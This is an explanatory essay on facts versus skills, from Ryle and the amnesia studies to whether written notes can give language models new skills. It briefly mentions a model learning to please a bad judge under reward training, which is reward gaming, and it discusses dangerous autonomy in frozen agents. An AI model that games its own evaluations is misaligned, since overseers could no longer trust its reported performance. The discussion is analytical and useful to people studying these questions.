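# Facts, skills and the limits of retrieval in AI systems

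## What is the difference between looking up a fact and having a skill?

A saxophone fingering chart shows which keys to press for each note. The left index finger alone gives a B, and adding the middle finger gives an A. A beginner can memorise the chart in an afternoon and still be unable to play a tune. Philosophers and psychologists say she has *declarative* knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case, but lacks *procedural* knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something. A person can state declarative knowledge, and others can look it up. People show procedural knowledge by doing the thing well across varied cases, which for a saxophonist includes playing tunes she has never rehearsed.

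Research on language models now uses the same two terms. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). Developers normally stop changing a model's internal numbers before they release it, so anything new must then reach the model as text. This looks like a small handicap for facts, but it may be a large one for skills if models are like people in this respect.

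### The two kinds of knowledge

The modern form of the distinction comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes him on how people learn each: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." Ryle thought that imparting a truth is fairly sudden, while inculcating a procedure is gradual. He also noticed that we say someone partly knows how to do something, but never that someone partly knows a fact.

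Psychologists have since identified more differences between the two. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, people can learn declarative material in a single exposure and use it flexibly in new situations, but recalling it is slow and deliberate. Non-declarative learning, which includes skill learning, is slow, may happen without the learner's awareness, and shows only as a change in behaviour. Once learned, a skill runs quickly, so a practised keyboard player can reach the keys sooner than she could name them. Skills are also hard to put into words, and the textbook chapter *Memory Systems* even describes procedural memories as ones that people cannot explicitly state. To show that skills take time to learn, Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, gives the example of the Baroque painter Artemisia Gentileschi, who inherited talent from her father but still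 needed several years of training.

Brain damage can remove one kind of learning and spare the other. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe two such findings in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* before turning to language models. Cohen and Squire reported in 1980 that people with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed text but remembered nothing of the training sessions. In 1996, Knowlton and colleagues found the reverse in patients with a disorder of the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain. These patients remembered their training sessions but failed to learn the habit-like classification task.

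The marks of a skill do not always occur together, however. Learning a long poem by heart takes many repetitions but gives the learner something she can recite, while learning a simple card trick may take one demonstration. Awareness and effort are also hard to look for in a machine, so good performance across varied cases is the mark that carries over best from people to programs.

Philosophers still dispute whether know-how is a special way of knowing facts. In a standard counterexample, an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil who can't swim, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil believes this but still can't swim. Defenders of the view reply that she grasps the right truth in an onlooker's form and needs to grasp it in a practical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese compares the practical form to a computer program,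 which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. Someone who represents a task this way can do the whole task because she can do each part. If that is right, written instructions might give a skill only to readers who can already perform each step.

### Where a language-model system can hold something

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that are set during training. Only further training changes them, and the information they hold lasts as long as that version of the model. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is a *frozen model*. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry information from one session to the next, points out that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they would delete a row from a database, and that large-scale editing of weights tends to damage the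 model's other abilities.

The *context* is the text a model can read while producing its answer, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Each new message changes it, and it is lost when the session ends, or earlier if the conversation outgrows the space. A model may also fail to use what is in its context. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which models made poor use of material in the middle of a long context, and others in which the length a model could use fell well short of the advertised one. As it reads, a model also builds up temporary internal calculations, which engineers call the key-value cache. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes these as working memory by default, because they last across sessions only if someone deliberately saves and reloads them.

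An *external store* is a set of files or a database outside the model. A person can write to it, and so can the model if it has the tools. The contents persist between sessions until someone changes or deletes them. Anyone with access can inspect them, which Han and colleagues consider the main advantage of this kind of memory. The drawback is that the model does not read the store directly. Software has to select an entry and copy it into the context, and it may select one that is outdated or irrelevant.

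The usual methods of giving a model something new each work on one or more of these places. *Retrieval augmentation* finds relevant entries in an external store and adds them to the context before the model answers. The system that gave the method its name fetched passages from Wikipedia. *In-context learning* means doing a task better because of examples or instructions in the context, with no change to the weights. For example, a model that reads five sentences in an invented code, each with its translation, may be able to translate a sixth. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights, either on examples of good answers or by rewarding successful attempts.

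*Continual learning* means getting lastingly better at tasks from experience gained after release. It describes a result, while the other three terms describe methods. Researchers in the field call the ability to learn new things *plasticity* and the ability to keep what was learned before *stability*. Most of them study changes to the weights, but a model with fixed weights and a growing store of information could also meet the definition.

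### Kind of knowledge and place of storage

Where something is stored does not determine whether it is a fact or a skill. Both can be stored in a model's weights or in text outside the model, though it is easy to equate the weights with skills and the outside text with facts. *TokMem* (2025), a paper on compact ways of storing procedures, describes most text-based memory systems as declarative, and likens methods that build behaviour into the model's parameters (another word for its weights) to procedural memory. This is a fair description of what engineers have mostly used each place for.

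| | In the weights | In text outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **A fact** | Asked for the capital of Australia, a model answers "Canberra" with no document to hand. | A model trained while Kazakhstan's capital had the name Nur-Sultan reads a later news report and answers "Astana". |
| **A procedure** | A model divides numbers it has never met, with no instructions. | A file sets out the steps of long division, and a model reads them and works through the sum. |

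Ding and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, a written lesson and a change to the weights may contain the same procedural knowledge, but in practice only the written lesson can be traced to a source, deleted or restored to an earlier version.

Peng and colleagues tested declarative memory and procedural knowledge together in the weights of one small model. For declarative memory, they used strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. The strings have no pattern, so a model can continue one correctly only if it has memorised it. A model that has memorised nothing needs 11 bits to encode each token (2 to the power 11 is 2,048), or 693 bits for the 63 tokens after the first. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits than this the trained model needed, summed over all the strings. For procedural knowledge, they used breadth-first search, a rule for exploring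 a network that visits everything near the start before moving further out. The model had to write out the correct sequence of steps on networks absent from its training data. After training on both tasks together, a model with 25 million weights held about 3.6 bits of random string per weight and got the whole search right on 93% of the new networks.

The two kinds of knowledge were not fully separate. When the researchers taught this model a second search rule, it kept about 54% of the stored information about the strings if they updated one part of the attention layers (the components that pass information between positions in the text), and about 19% if they updated another part. It learned the new rule equally well in both cases. Random strings are a weak substitute for facts, because facts are related to one another. Still, the experiment shows that training on text can leave a usable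 procedure in the weights, at least when the text consists of worked examples.

That result bears on a much stronger claim in *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of whether models can apply the methods of well-known investors. The paper calls text "a declarative medium" and argues that models trained on it cannot reliably learn procedures. The argument relies on the psychologist John Anderson's theory that people turn facts into skills through practice, and it claims that training on text alone contains no practice. But text can record someone carrying out a procedure line by line, as well as describe it, and a model that learns to predict each line is doing something much closer to practice than to hearing a lecture. Peng's result, which comes from tidy networks, doesn't show whether this is close enough for a task as loosely defined as judging a company.

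The lower right-hand cell of the table is disputed. A recipe for long division gives these steps: see how many times the divisor goes into the leading digits, write that number down, multiply, subtract, bring down the next digit, and repeat. If a model failed at long division without the recipe and succeeded with it, on problem after problem, it would have gained something that the word "fact" describes badly. The skill would belong to the model and the file together. One could instead call the recipe a list of statements about division, hence declarative, and hold that a file never contains a skill. But then "retrieval supplies only facts" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what a system can do after reading the file.

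As a claim about performance, "retrieval supplies only facts" could turn out to be false. It implies that stored text will help a model answer questions whose answers the text contains, but will not help it do new kinds of work. Whether this is true matters in practice because developers already write down procedures for *agents*, which are models that act over many steps through tools such as a terminal or a browser. These procedures are kept in *skill files*, stored packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent opens when a task seems to need them.

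### Taking the text away

One way to find out whether a system has learned something or is looking it up is to remove the stored text and see what the system can still do. Someone who reads each note off a fingering chart has to stop playing when the chart is taken away, but a trained player can continue.

Testing a model without outside sources is an established procedure for facts. The 2025 survey *Memory in Large Language Models* defines a model's parametric memory by whether the model can retrieve facts without an outside source. It describes an early study, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which asked BERT-large, a language model from 2018, questions without giving it any documents. On one set of questions, the right answer was among BERT-large's ten best guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for DrQA, a system that could search through text. Ten guesses is a lenient standard.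 On another set, where only the first guess counted, BERT-large scored 10.5%.

For skills, the comparison needs tasks instead of questions. *ReTTT* (2026) tested a model called Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and used a separate step to draw procedural lessons from the model's experience. With its weights frozen, the model succeeded on 47.1% of tasks without the lessons and 53.6% with them in its context. When the researchers used the lessons to train the weights, success reached 63.6%. For this one model in one simulated setting, written lessons improved performance, but less than training did.

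A drop in performance after the text is removed shows that the system depended on the text, but not what the text contributed. A model may fail at a task because it lacks one password or one unit of measurement, and a note that supplies the missing item will then seem to have taught the whole skill. The tasks should therefore differ from any worked examples in the text, so that the model cannot succeed by copying, and the comparison should include a note that gives the relevant facts but leaves out the procedure. If that note raises the score as much as the full text does, the model already had the skill.

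Such tests bear on whether a frozen model with a good store can learn to do kinds of work it could not do at release, or whether that requires changing the weights. They also bear on *dangerous autonomy*, the ability of an AI system to carry out a seriously harmful course of action over many steps without human direction. If text cannot confer skills, a frozen agent can never become more skilled than it was when its training ended, which would seem to limit the harm it could do. But this limit offers little protection if the agent already has the skills the harm requires and lacks only a piece of information, such as an address, a password or the name of the software a target runs.

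## Can people gain a skill by being told facts?

In a lecture in November 1945, four years before *The Concept of Mind* appeared, Ryle argued that people cannot gain a skill by being told facts. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who tells a poor opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite any of them, yet he may play as badly as before. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, and if he does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it.

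Ryle used a regress argument to show that no further set of facts would give the opponent the clever player's skill. The clever player may have left out which maxim suits which position, but that is just another set of facts.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking the view that people act intelligently by first considering a suitable proposition (a statement that can be true or false) and then doing what it recommends. He called people who hold this view *intellectualists*. To refute them, he took their view as a starting assumption and followed it through:

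1. A player moves intelligently only if she first considers a suitable maxim, such as "get your king to safety early".
2. Considering maxims is also something that people do well or badly. A poor player may dwell on a maxim about endgames when the game has barely begun.
3. By the assumption in step 1, then, she considers her maxim intelligently only if she has first considered another one, about which maxims to think of in the opening.
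4. She can consider that one well or badly too, so she needs yet another, and so on without end.

Nobody could finish such a series, so nobody could ever make an intelligent move. But people do, so the assumption must be false. Ryle compares the problem to borrowing money in a world where nobody has any to lend. In the 1949 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he similarly argues that if every intelligent operation needed an earlier one, nobody could ever begin.

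Getting from a maxim to an act poses a similar problem. Ryle illustrates it with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. Suppose the premises are that all trains on this line stop at Reading and that this train is on this line. The teacher adds that if both premises are true, then this train stops at Reading. The pupil agrees, but still can't see why the train must stop there. The teacher could add a longer "if" statement that includes all three, but the pupil could accept that too and still not see why the conclusion follows. He lacks the ability to move from some truths to another, and Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference consists in having this ability.

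The philosopher Jason Stanley has replied that such a pupil does not really understand the word "if", because anyone who understands it is disposed to draw the conclusion. This reply depends on a disputed theory of meaning. It is also a partial concession to Ryle, because it makes understanding a sentence depend partly on being able to use it.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

The regress argument works only if people must consider a proposition before they can use it, and the philosopher Carl Ginet denied in 1975 that they must. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, but she does not say this to herself first.

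*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) builds on this reply by arguing that only intentional actions require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If a person can bring a relevant proposition to mind without intending to, then doing so requires no know-how, and the series stops at the first step.

Later critics have tried to revive the regress argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that people can do something intelligently without intending to, as when a driver who is reversing remembers to check the blind spot. Good chess players differ from poor ones partly in which maxims come to mind without deliberate effort. If that difference is also know-how, intellectualists must explain it by further propositions, and the regress returns. Intellectualists answer that recalling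 the right maxim may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This answer blocks the regress but doesn't explain why the right maxim comes to one player and not the other.

Stanley and Williamson also had a positive case, which they drew from grammar. To say that Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper is to say that she knows a fact that answers the question "where?". "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so they take it to mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "how?". Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their full analysis, which uses the example of Hannah and her bicycle. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way of riding, call it *w*, such that:

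- Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle; and
- she thinks of this fact under a *practical mode of presentation*.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A walker may know a mountain both as the peak outside her window and as a name on a map, without realising they are the same mountain. The pupil whose instructor points to a swimmer likewise knows of a way to swim, but does not think of it under the practical mode. If Stanley and Williamson did not require the practical mode, their account would imply that every attentive spectator has the skill.

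Critics have mostly criticized the idea of a "practical mode of presentation". One worry is that the phrase may just be another name for know-how, in which case the analysis assumes what it set out to explain. Pavese uses a comparison with a computer program to try to explain the phrase without this circularity. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes does not solve the problem, because for any fact about how to swim, it seems that someone could know the fact and be unable to swim.

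Stanley has tried to do without the practical mode by requiring the learner to know how she could swim in her present physical state, not merely after training. A case from Glick is a problem for this proposal too. Mary is a strong swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, truthfully, that this is how she can swim with the body she has today. Mary now knows the required fact, but she would still drown if she fell into the pool.

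Intellectualists and their opponents disagree about what know-how is, but both accept that telling someone how to swim does not make them able to swim. If Mark tells John that Turin is in northern Italy, and John believes him, John then knows it. But if Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, John does not know how to swim just from being told. Opponents of intellectualism take this as evidence that know-how is not factual knowledge. Intellectualists reply that some factual knowledge doesn't pass from person to person in words either. For example, a witness who saw a murder knows something that a juror who hears about it does not.

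### What a rule book can give

Some people learn to do things by reading. The philosopher Yuri Cath describes Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light fittings, looks up how to change a bulb in a book of household jobs, and understands the instructions perfectly. Most people would say Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb, though he has never changed one.

Charlie succeeds because the instructions rely on things he can already do, such as gripping, turning and telling a bulb from its socket. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that following an instruction manual takes one or more skills. The reader has to know what screws and screwdrivers are and how to use a screwdriver. If all skilled action depended on instructions, the reader would also need instructions for applying the instructions, then further instructions for applying those, and so on, so some skills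 must work without instructions.

The replies to Ryle do not refute this part of his argument. Ginet, Stanley and Williamson deny that people must consult a proposition to use what they know, but they do not show that someone who *is* consulting a rule book could manage with rules alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* reads Ryle's argument as being about people who consult recipes and other instructions to guide their actions. On this reading, modern disputes about unspoken mental states partly miss his point.

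The regress shows that a reader must bring some know-how to the book, and that more pages can never replace all of it. It does not establish Ryle's stronger conclusion that nobody can build up know-how by accumulating factual knowledge, nor does it show that every new skill needs its own training. A reader who already has many abilities, including the ability to choose and apply rules sensibly, might get a great deal from a book that would be useless to Ryle's chess pupil.

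Ryle thought that people who already know how to cook or fish extract rules from what they do, and that these rules then help beginners. He called them "banisters for toddlers". Beginners also need exercises, criticism and examples. Ryle distinguished drill, which teaches a circus seal to perform a trick without thought, from training, which teaches a recruit to shoot and read maps in a way that lets him judge his own performance and correct his mistakes.

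In the same lecture, Ryle argued that even knowing a fact depends on know-how. A man may be able to recite a table of road distances that includes the distance from Oxford to Henley. But if someone tells him how far Henley is from Nettlebed, a village between the two, and he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, we would hesitate to say that he still knows the distance he recites. Ryle called this museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession. A person who looks up a figure therefore still needs the know-how to use it.

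### Skill learning in amnesia

Philosophers can argue about the swimmer as a thought experiment, but psychologists could test the question more directly, because some people with brain damage can't retain new facts. If such a person can still learn a skill, she isn't learning it by accumulating remembered facts.

The best-known case is H.M., a man with severe epilepsy. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including about the front half of the hippocampus, which is important for forming new memories. *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) described the result. H.M. had dense amnesia for everything that happened after the operation, but his memory of events more than 19 months before it was intact. His intelligence was above average, and he could hold new information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *The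 Nature of Amnesia*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported an experiment in which H.M. traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. This is awkward for everyone at first, because a movement away from the body looks like a movement towards it. H.M. made fewer errors as he practised over three days, though on each new day he had no memory of having done the task before. Suzanne Corkin, another psychologist, later trained him on other tracking and coordination tasks and again found nearly normal improvement from session to session.

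One man's results could reflect some peculiarity of his brain or his operation, but larger studies have found the same pattern:

| Study | Who took part | What they practised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milner, 1962 | H.M. | Tracing a star seen in a mirror | Errors fell over three days, with no memory of earlier sessions |
| Cohen and Squire, 1980 | Amnesic patients and matched controls | Reading mirror-reversed words | Patients improved at the normal rate and kept the skill for at least three months |
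| Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) | Patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease, and controls | Tracing a pattern seen in a mirror | Patients acquired the skill, and kept it over 24-hour intervals, as well as controls |
| Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia* | 28 amnesic patients and 66 controls | Rotor pursuit: keeping a pointer on a moving target | All 28 patients learned normally |

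Cohen and Squire's experiment mattered because it extended the finding beyond motor skill. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.*, recall that for some time researchers treated motor skill as an exception and supposed that amnesia damaged all other memory. The patients learned to read reversed words, which is a perceptual skill, while remembering little of the words themselves. Cohen and Squire described the difference, in Ryle's terms, as one between knowing how and knowing that.

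Gabrieli and colleagues found that their patients transferred what they had learned to a different pattern as well as the controls did, and that H.M. still had the skill a year later. Both findings make the result look more like a skill and less like a fixed habit. In Tranel and colleagues' study, 15 patients had damage to the inner temporal lobes and the other 13 had damage to the basal forebrain, a region near the front of the brain, so skill can survive damage at either site.

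### What the patients were told

Stanley and Krakauer (2013) argue in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that these experiments fall well short of proving that skill does not depend on knowing facts, though they are often taken to prove it. Each time H.M. did the mirror task, an experimenter first told him what to do. He used that information while he had it and then forgot it. Unlike a tennis player, who can walk on to the court and start a match, he could not have begun without someone explaining the task again.

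Stanley and Krakauer's best evidence is a 2010 study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools. Nobody could tell what the tools did by looking at or handling them, so the patients had to be told. With practice the patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when the experimenters explained each tool and its use again every day. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a motor skill has two components. One is knowledge of what to do, which amnesic patients can't accumulate. The other is *motor acuity*, which means making a chosen movement more smoothly and with less variation. They compare acuity to sharper eyesight and don't count it as knowledge.

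They also predict that healthy learners would eventually overtake the patients even if both groups gained acuity equally fast. A healthy learner might notice that a certain posture makes the tool easier to control, remember it and build on it the next day. Facts can also teach people about actions they would never discover through repetition alone. A high jumper who learns of the Fosbury flop, in which the jumper goes over the bar backwards, has a new movement to practise.

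Other findings support a closer tie between facts and skill than the early work on amnesia suggested. A patient known as L.S.J. lost much of her general knowledge, including which artists painted famous works, but kept factual knowledge connected with art, music, aviation and driving, all of which she had been skilled at. The researchers quoted in *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, from Neuroscience News, say this pattern fits Stanley and Krakauer's proposal. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, also supports them, drawing on the study of athletes. But Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, think Stanley and Krakauer contradict themselves by treating knowledge and skill as separate while arguing that one depends on the other.

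The objection refutes the claim that a whole skill such as tennis can exist without factual knowledge, but it does not explain H.M.'s improvement. He received instructions on both the first and third days and did better on the third, so the instructions can't account for the difference. They covered the task of tracing the star but could not convey how to adjust his hand to the mirror, which he learned by practicing. Whether to call the gain "skill" or only "acuity" is partly a question of terminology, though its transfer to a new pattern suggests that he learned more than how to make one movement more smoothly.

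### From instructions to rules that run by themselves

Najenson and Fresco complain in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* (2021) that neither intellectualists nor their opponents have explained what practice does for a learner. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a detailed explanation in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), as part of his theory ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought).

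In ACT, a learner first stores instructions as facts. She then *interprets* these facts using general procedures she already has for following instructions. She recalls a step, works out what it requires in the current case, does it, and recalls the next. This is slow, and she has to keep the instructions in mind along with the problem. Anderson noted that beginners often recite instructions to themselves as they work, and that the reciting fades as they improve.

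With practice, the learner builds *condition-action rules*, also called production rules, of the form "if the situation is X, do Y". When the condition holds, she acts without needing to recall the instruction behind the rule. Anderson called this change *knowledge compilation*, after the compilers that translate a program into a form a computer can run directly.

Column addition makes a small example. Suppose a child who can add single digits is learning to add 47 and 38. Before compilation, she has memorised these instructions:

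- Start with the right-hand column.
- Add the digits in the column.
- If the total is ten or more, write its last digit and carry 1 to the next column.
- Move one column to the left and repeat, adding anything you carried.

She recalls the first instruction and finds the 7 and the 8. She recalls the second, then has to recall a separate fact, that 7 and 8 make 15. She recalls the third, checks that 15 is at least ten, writes 5 and carries 1. Then she moves left, adds 4, 3 and the carried 1, and writes 8. She gets the right answer, 85, but she has to recall several things to work out each digit.

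After many sums, she has a rule like this: *if the goal is to add a column containing 7 and 8, with nothing carried in, then write 5 and carry 1.* Two processes produce it. *Proceduralisation* builds the remembered facts into the rule, so she no longer has to recall that 7 and 8 make 15 or what to do with a total of ten or more. *Composition* merges steps that regularly follow one another, so she adds, writes and carries in a single action when she sees the column.

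The new rule is faster but narrower. The fact that 7 and 8 make 15 can also help her take 8 from 15, whereas the compiled rule applies only when she is adding a column. ACT thus offers a reason why people can use a fact slowly for many purposes but a skill quickly for only one. It also accommodates Ryle's point. The child could not have used the instructions without general procedures for following them, and the regress stops because she runs those procedures without looking them up.

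ACT describes school arithmetic better than it describes H.M.'s tracing. His instructions contained nothing about how to move a hand he could see only in a mirror, so practice must have taught him something that wasn't in them. People also pick up many skills with little or no instruction. Ryle mentions the clever cook who has never considered a general principle of cooking, and small children speak their first language before anyone teaches them its grammar. In later versions of ACT, Anderson gave a larger role to learning from worked examples.

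### The power law of practice

However practice works, its effect on speed has a characteristic shape. In many tasks people improve fast at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists describe this with the *power law of practice*:

*T* = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *T* is the time a person takes on her *N*th attempt, *a* is the time she took on the first, and *b* is a positive number that measures how fast she learns. The law implies that each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by the same proportion, which is 20% when *b* is about 0.32.

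Suppose that the child takes 60 seconds over her first sum and learns at this rate:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 60 | 48 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 13 |

She does her second sum 12 seconds faster than her first, but later she needs 64 more sums, from the 64th to the 128th, to get about 3 seconds faster.

George Snoddy found this kind of curve in 1926 in a mirror-tracing task, and in 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that it fitted results from a wide range of physical and mental tasks. The exact formula is open to doubt, because in 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues examined the records of individual learners and found that an exponential curve usually fitted them better than a power law. In an exponential curve, each attempt removes a constant fraction of the time the learner can still save. Averaging people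 who learn at different rates can produce a power law that few of them follow individually. On either curve, gains shrink with practice but continue long after the learner knows the instructions.

The child got her first sum right by following instructions, which worked because she could already read digits, add them and follow steps in order. She needed practice to cut her time from 60 seconds to 13, and rereading the instructions could not have replaced it. H.M. could improve in this way even though he forgot the instructions every day, which is good evidence that the brain keeps learning from instructions and learning from practice at least partly separate. But in most of what people call skills, the two work together. A learner often starts from what someone has told her, and practice makes her quick and reliable and sometimes teaches her things that nobody could have put into words.

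## Why do some researchers say notes cannot replace practice for language models?

H.M. benefited from practice he could not remember. A language model that writes notes for its later sessions is in the opposite position, because the notes last but the practice leaves no trace in its weights. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that this is a severe handicap.

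Patel says users can teach a language model only by writing instructions. He compares this to a saxophone school where each pupil gets one attempt. As soon as a pupil makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the pupil after him. Patel thinks no child would learn this way, however good the instructions became. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting.

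Patel's pupils can't practise, but they are also complete beginners. A clarinettist who read the same instructions might manage a simple tune, because she could already read music, control her breath and finger similar keys. A model may be closer to the clarinettist in some kinds of work and to the beginner in others. Playing the saxophone also depends on small movements that are hard to describe, like the adjustments H.M. learned at the mirror, while much office work consists of text.

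### Editing a podcast

Patel has used language models for office work of this kind. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools from them to help produce his podcast. He asked models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post online and write essays with him. These tasks are short and use only language, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He complained less about the score than about the lack of improvement. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but rewriting a model's standing instructions didn't produce comparable improvement.

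He did see models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model his version, it may start to make good ones. The model loses this grasp of his style when the session ends.

Saving a summary of the session only partly helps. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shortens long sessions into summaries so it can keep working. Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the summary left out the reason for the optimisation.

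That last failure is weak evidence for his argument, because the missing reason was a fact that one more sentence in the summary could have supplied. Choosing clips is a better example, since an editor may not be able to explain why one clip works and another doesn't. Even so, the model improved after seeing a rewritten paragraph, so a file of such paragraphs might convey some of Patel's taste to the model in the next session. His essay doesn't report testing this.

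Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied below the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as a model does when developers fine-tune it by reward. In his view models are worse at this in two respects:

- *Self-checking.* A learner has to judge correctly whether she did well. A model's judgement also has to hold up when training pushes the model to score well by that same judgement, because otherwise it will learn to please a bad judge.
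- *Sample efficiency.* This is how much a learner gains from each example. People can often work out what caused a failure and learn a lot from it, while models need many more attempts.

Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree and expects them to shrink. He also thinks that simple fine-tuning with a little reward training would probably fix the podcast tasks, although no company offers this as an easy feature. When another reader asked for evidence that reward training was becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded there was no strong public evidence of recent gains. He inferred the gains partly from how much money AI companies could earn by achieving them.

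Greenblatt wants to let the model practise by changing its weights, so he is not defending notes. He disagrees with Patel mainly about how hard that is. His other objection is more damaging to Patel's case. He says that in most useful tasks, something other than a lack of learning on the job limits models. In mid-2025 they could not match a human programmer who had three hours to work, and he thought this was usually because they were confused or poor at acting over many steps.

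Later progress in programming supports him. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering, describes models completing very large jobs whose results are easy to check. Developers removed much of the old limit by training better models before release, without giving them a way to learn afterwards. But programming also has the fullest written records of any field, so it may be a poor guide to podcast editing.

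### Why train skills in one by one?

Patel added a different argument in December 2025, based on how AI companies spend their money. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes an industry of suppliers that build *training environments*, which are simulated tasks where a model earns reward for success. Some teach a model to use a web browser, and others to build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending makes sense only if the companies expect models to remain poor at learning on the job:

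1. Either models will soon teach themselves new skills at work, or they won't.
2. If they will, there is little point in paying to train those skills in beforehand.
3. If they won't, then *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he roughly defines as AI that could completely automate 95% of office jobs, is not close.

Patel points out that people don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might ever use. He describes a dinner where a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the next small task will be different, so building a training program for each would not be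 worthwhile.

He considers the objection that training a skill once is more efficient than having each copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs also require many skills specific to one company. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens step 2. If training common skills in advance is efficient anyway, the fact that companies do it is weak evidence of what they think models can learn later.

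Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another explanation in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reward training, which he said does not aim to teach a model every skill, with the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text. OpenAI's early model GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. Its successor, GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had specifically taught it. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, roughly as a statistician would by fitting a line. Amodei expects reward training to have the same effect if the range of training environments is broad enough.

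If he is right, companies could be training many skills separately to produce a model that needs less training to learn the next skill, and Patel's two options would not be the only ones. His evidence was the history of text prediction, which shows that broad training can generalise but not that it will extend to one laboratory's slides.

### Forecasts of learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

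Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that the second date was their only serious disagreement. He gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to become better than the best human programmers at about the time they can do Patel's taxes. AI research would then speed up, and speed up again once machines could do all of it, so inventions that seem due in 2032 would arrive within months. *AI 2027* describes an early, crude form of this learning, in which a company fine-tunes its model every week, and eventually every day, on new material that includes more and more records of real work.

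Patel was not persuaded by the plan. In December he compared it to losing money on every sale but hoping to make it up in volume. Researchers have worked on human-like learning for most of a century, and he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher that lacks a child's ability to learn would solve it. Greenblatt disagrees. He expects machines to fully automate AI research before they can learn from experience as efficiently as the best people, because they can compensate with huge amounts of practice and share what one copy learns with all the others. The Redwood Research post puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice its author's earlier estimate.

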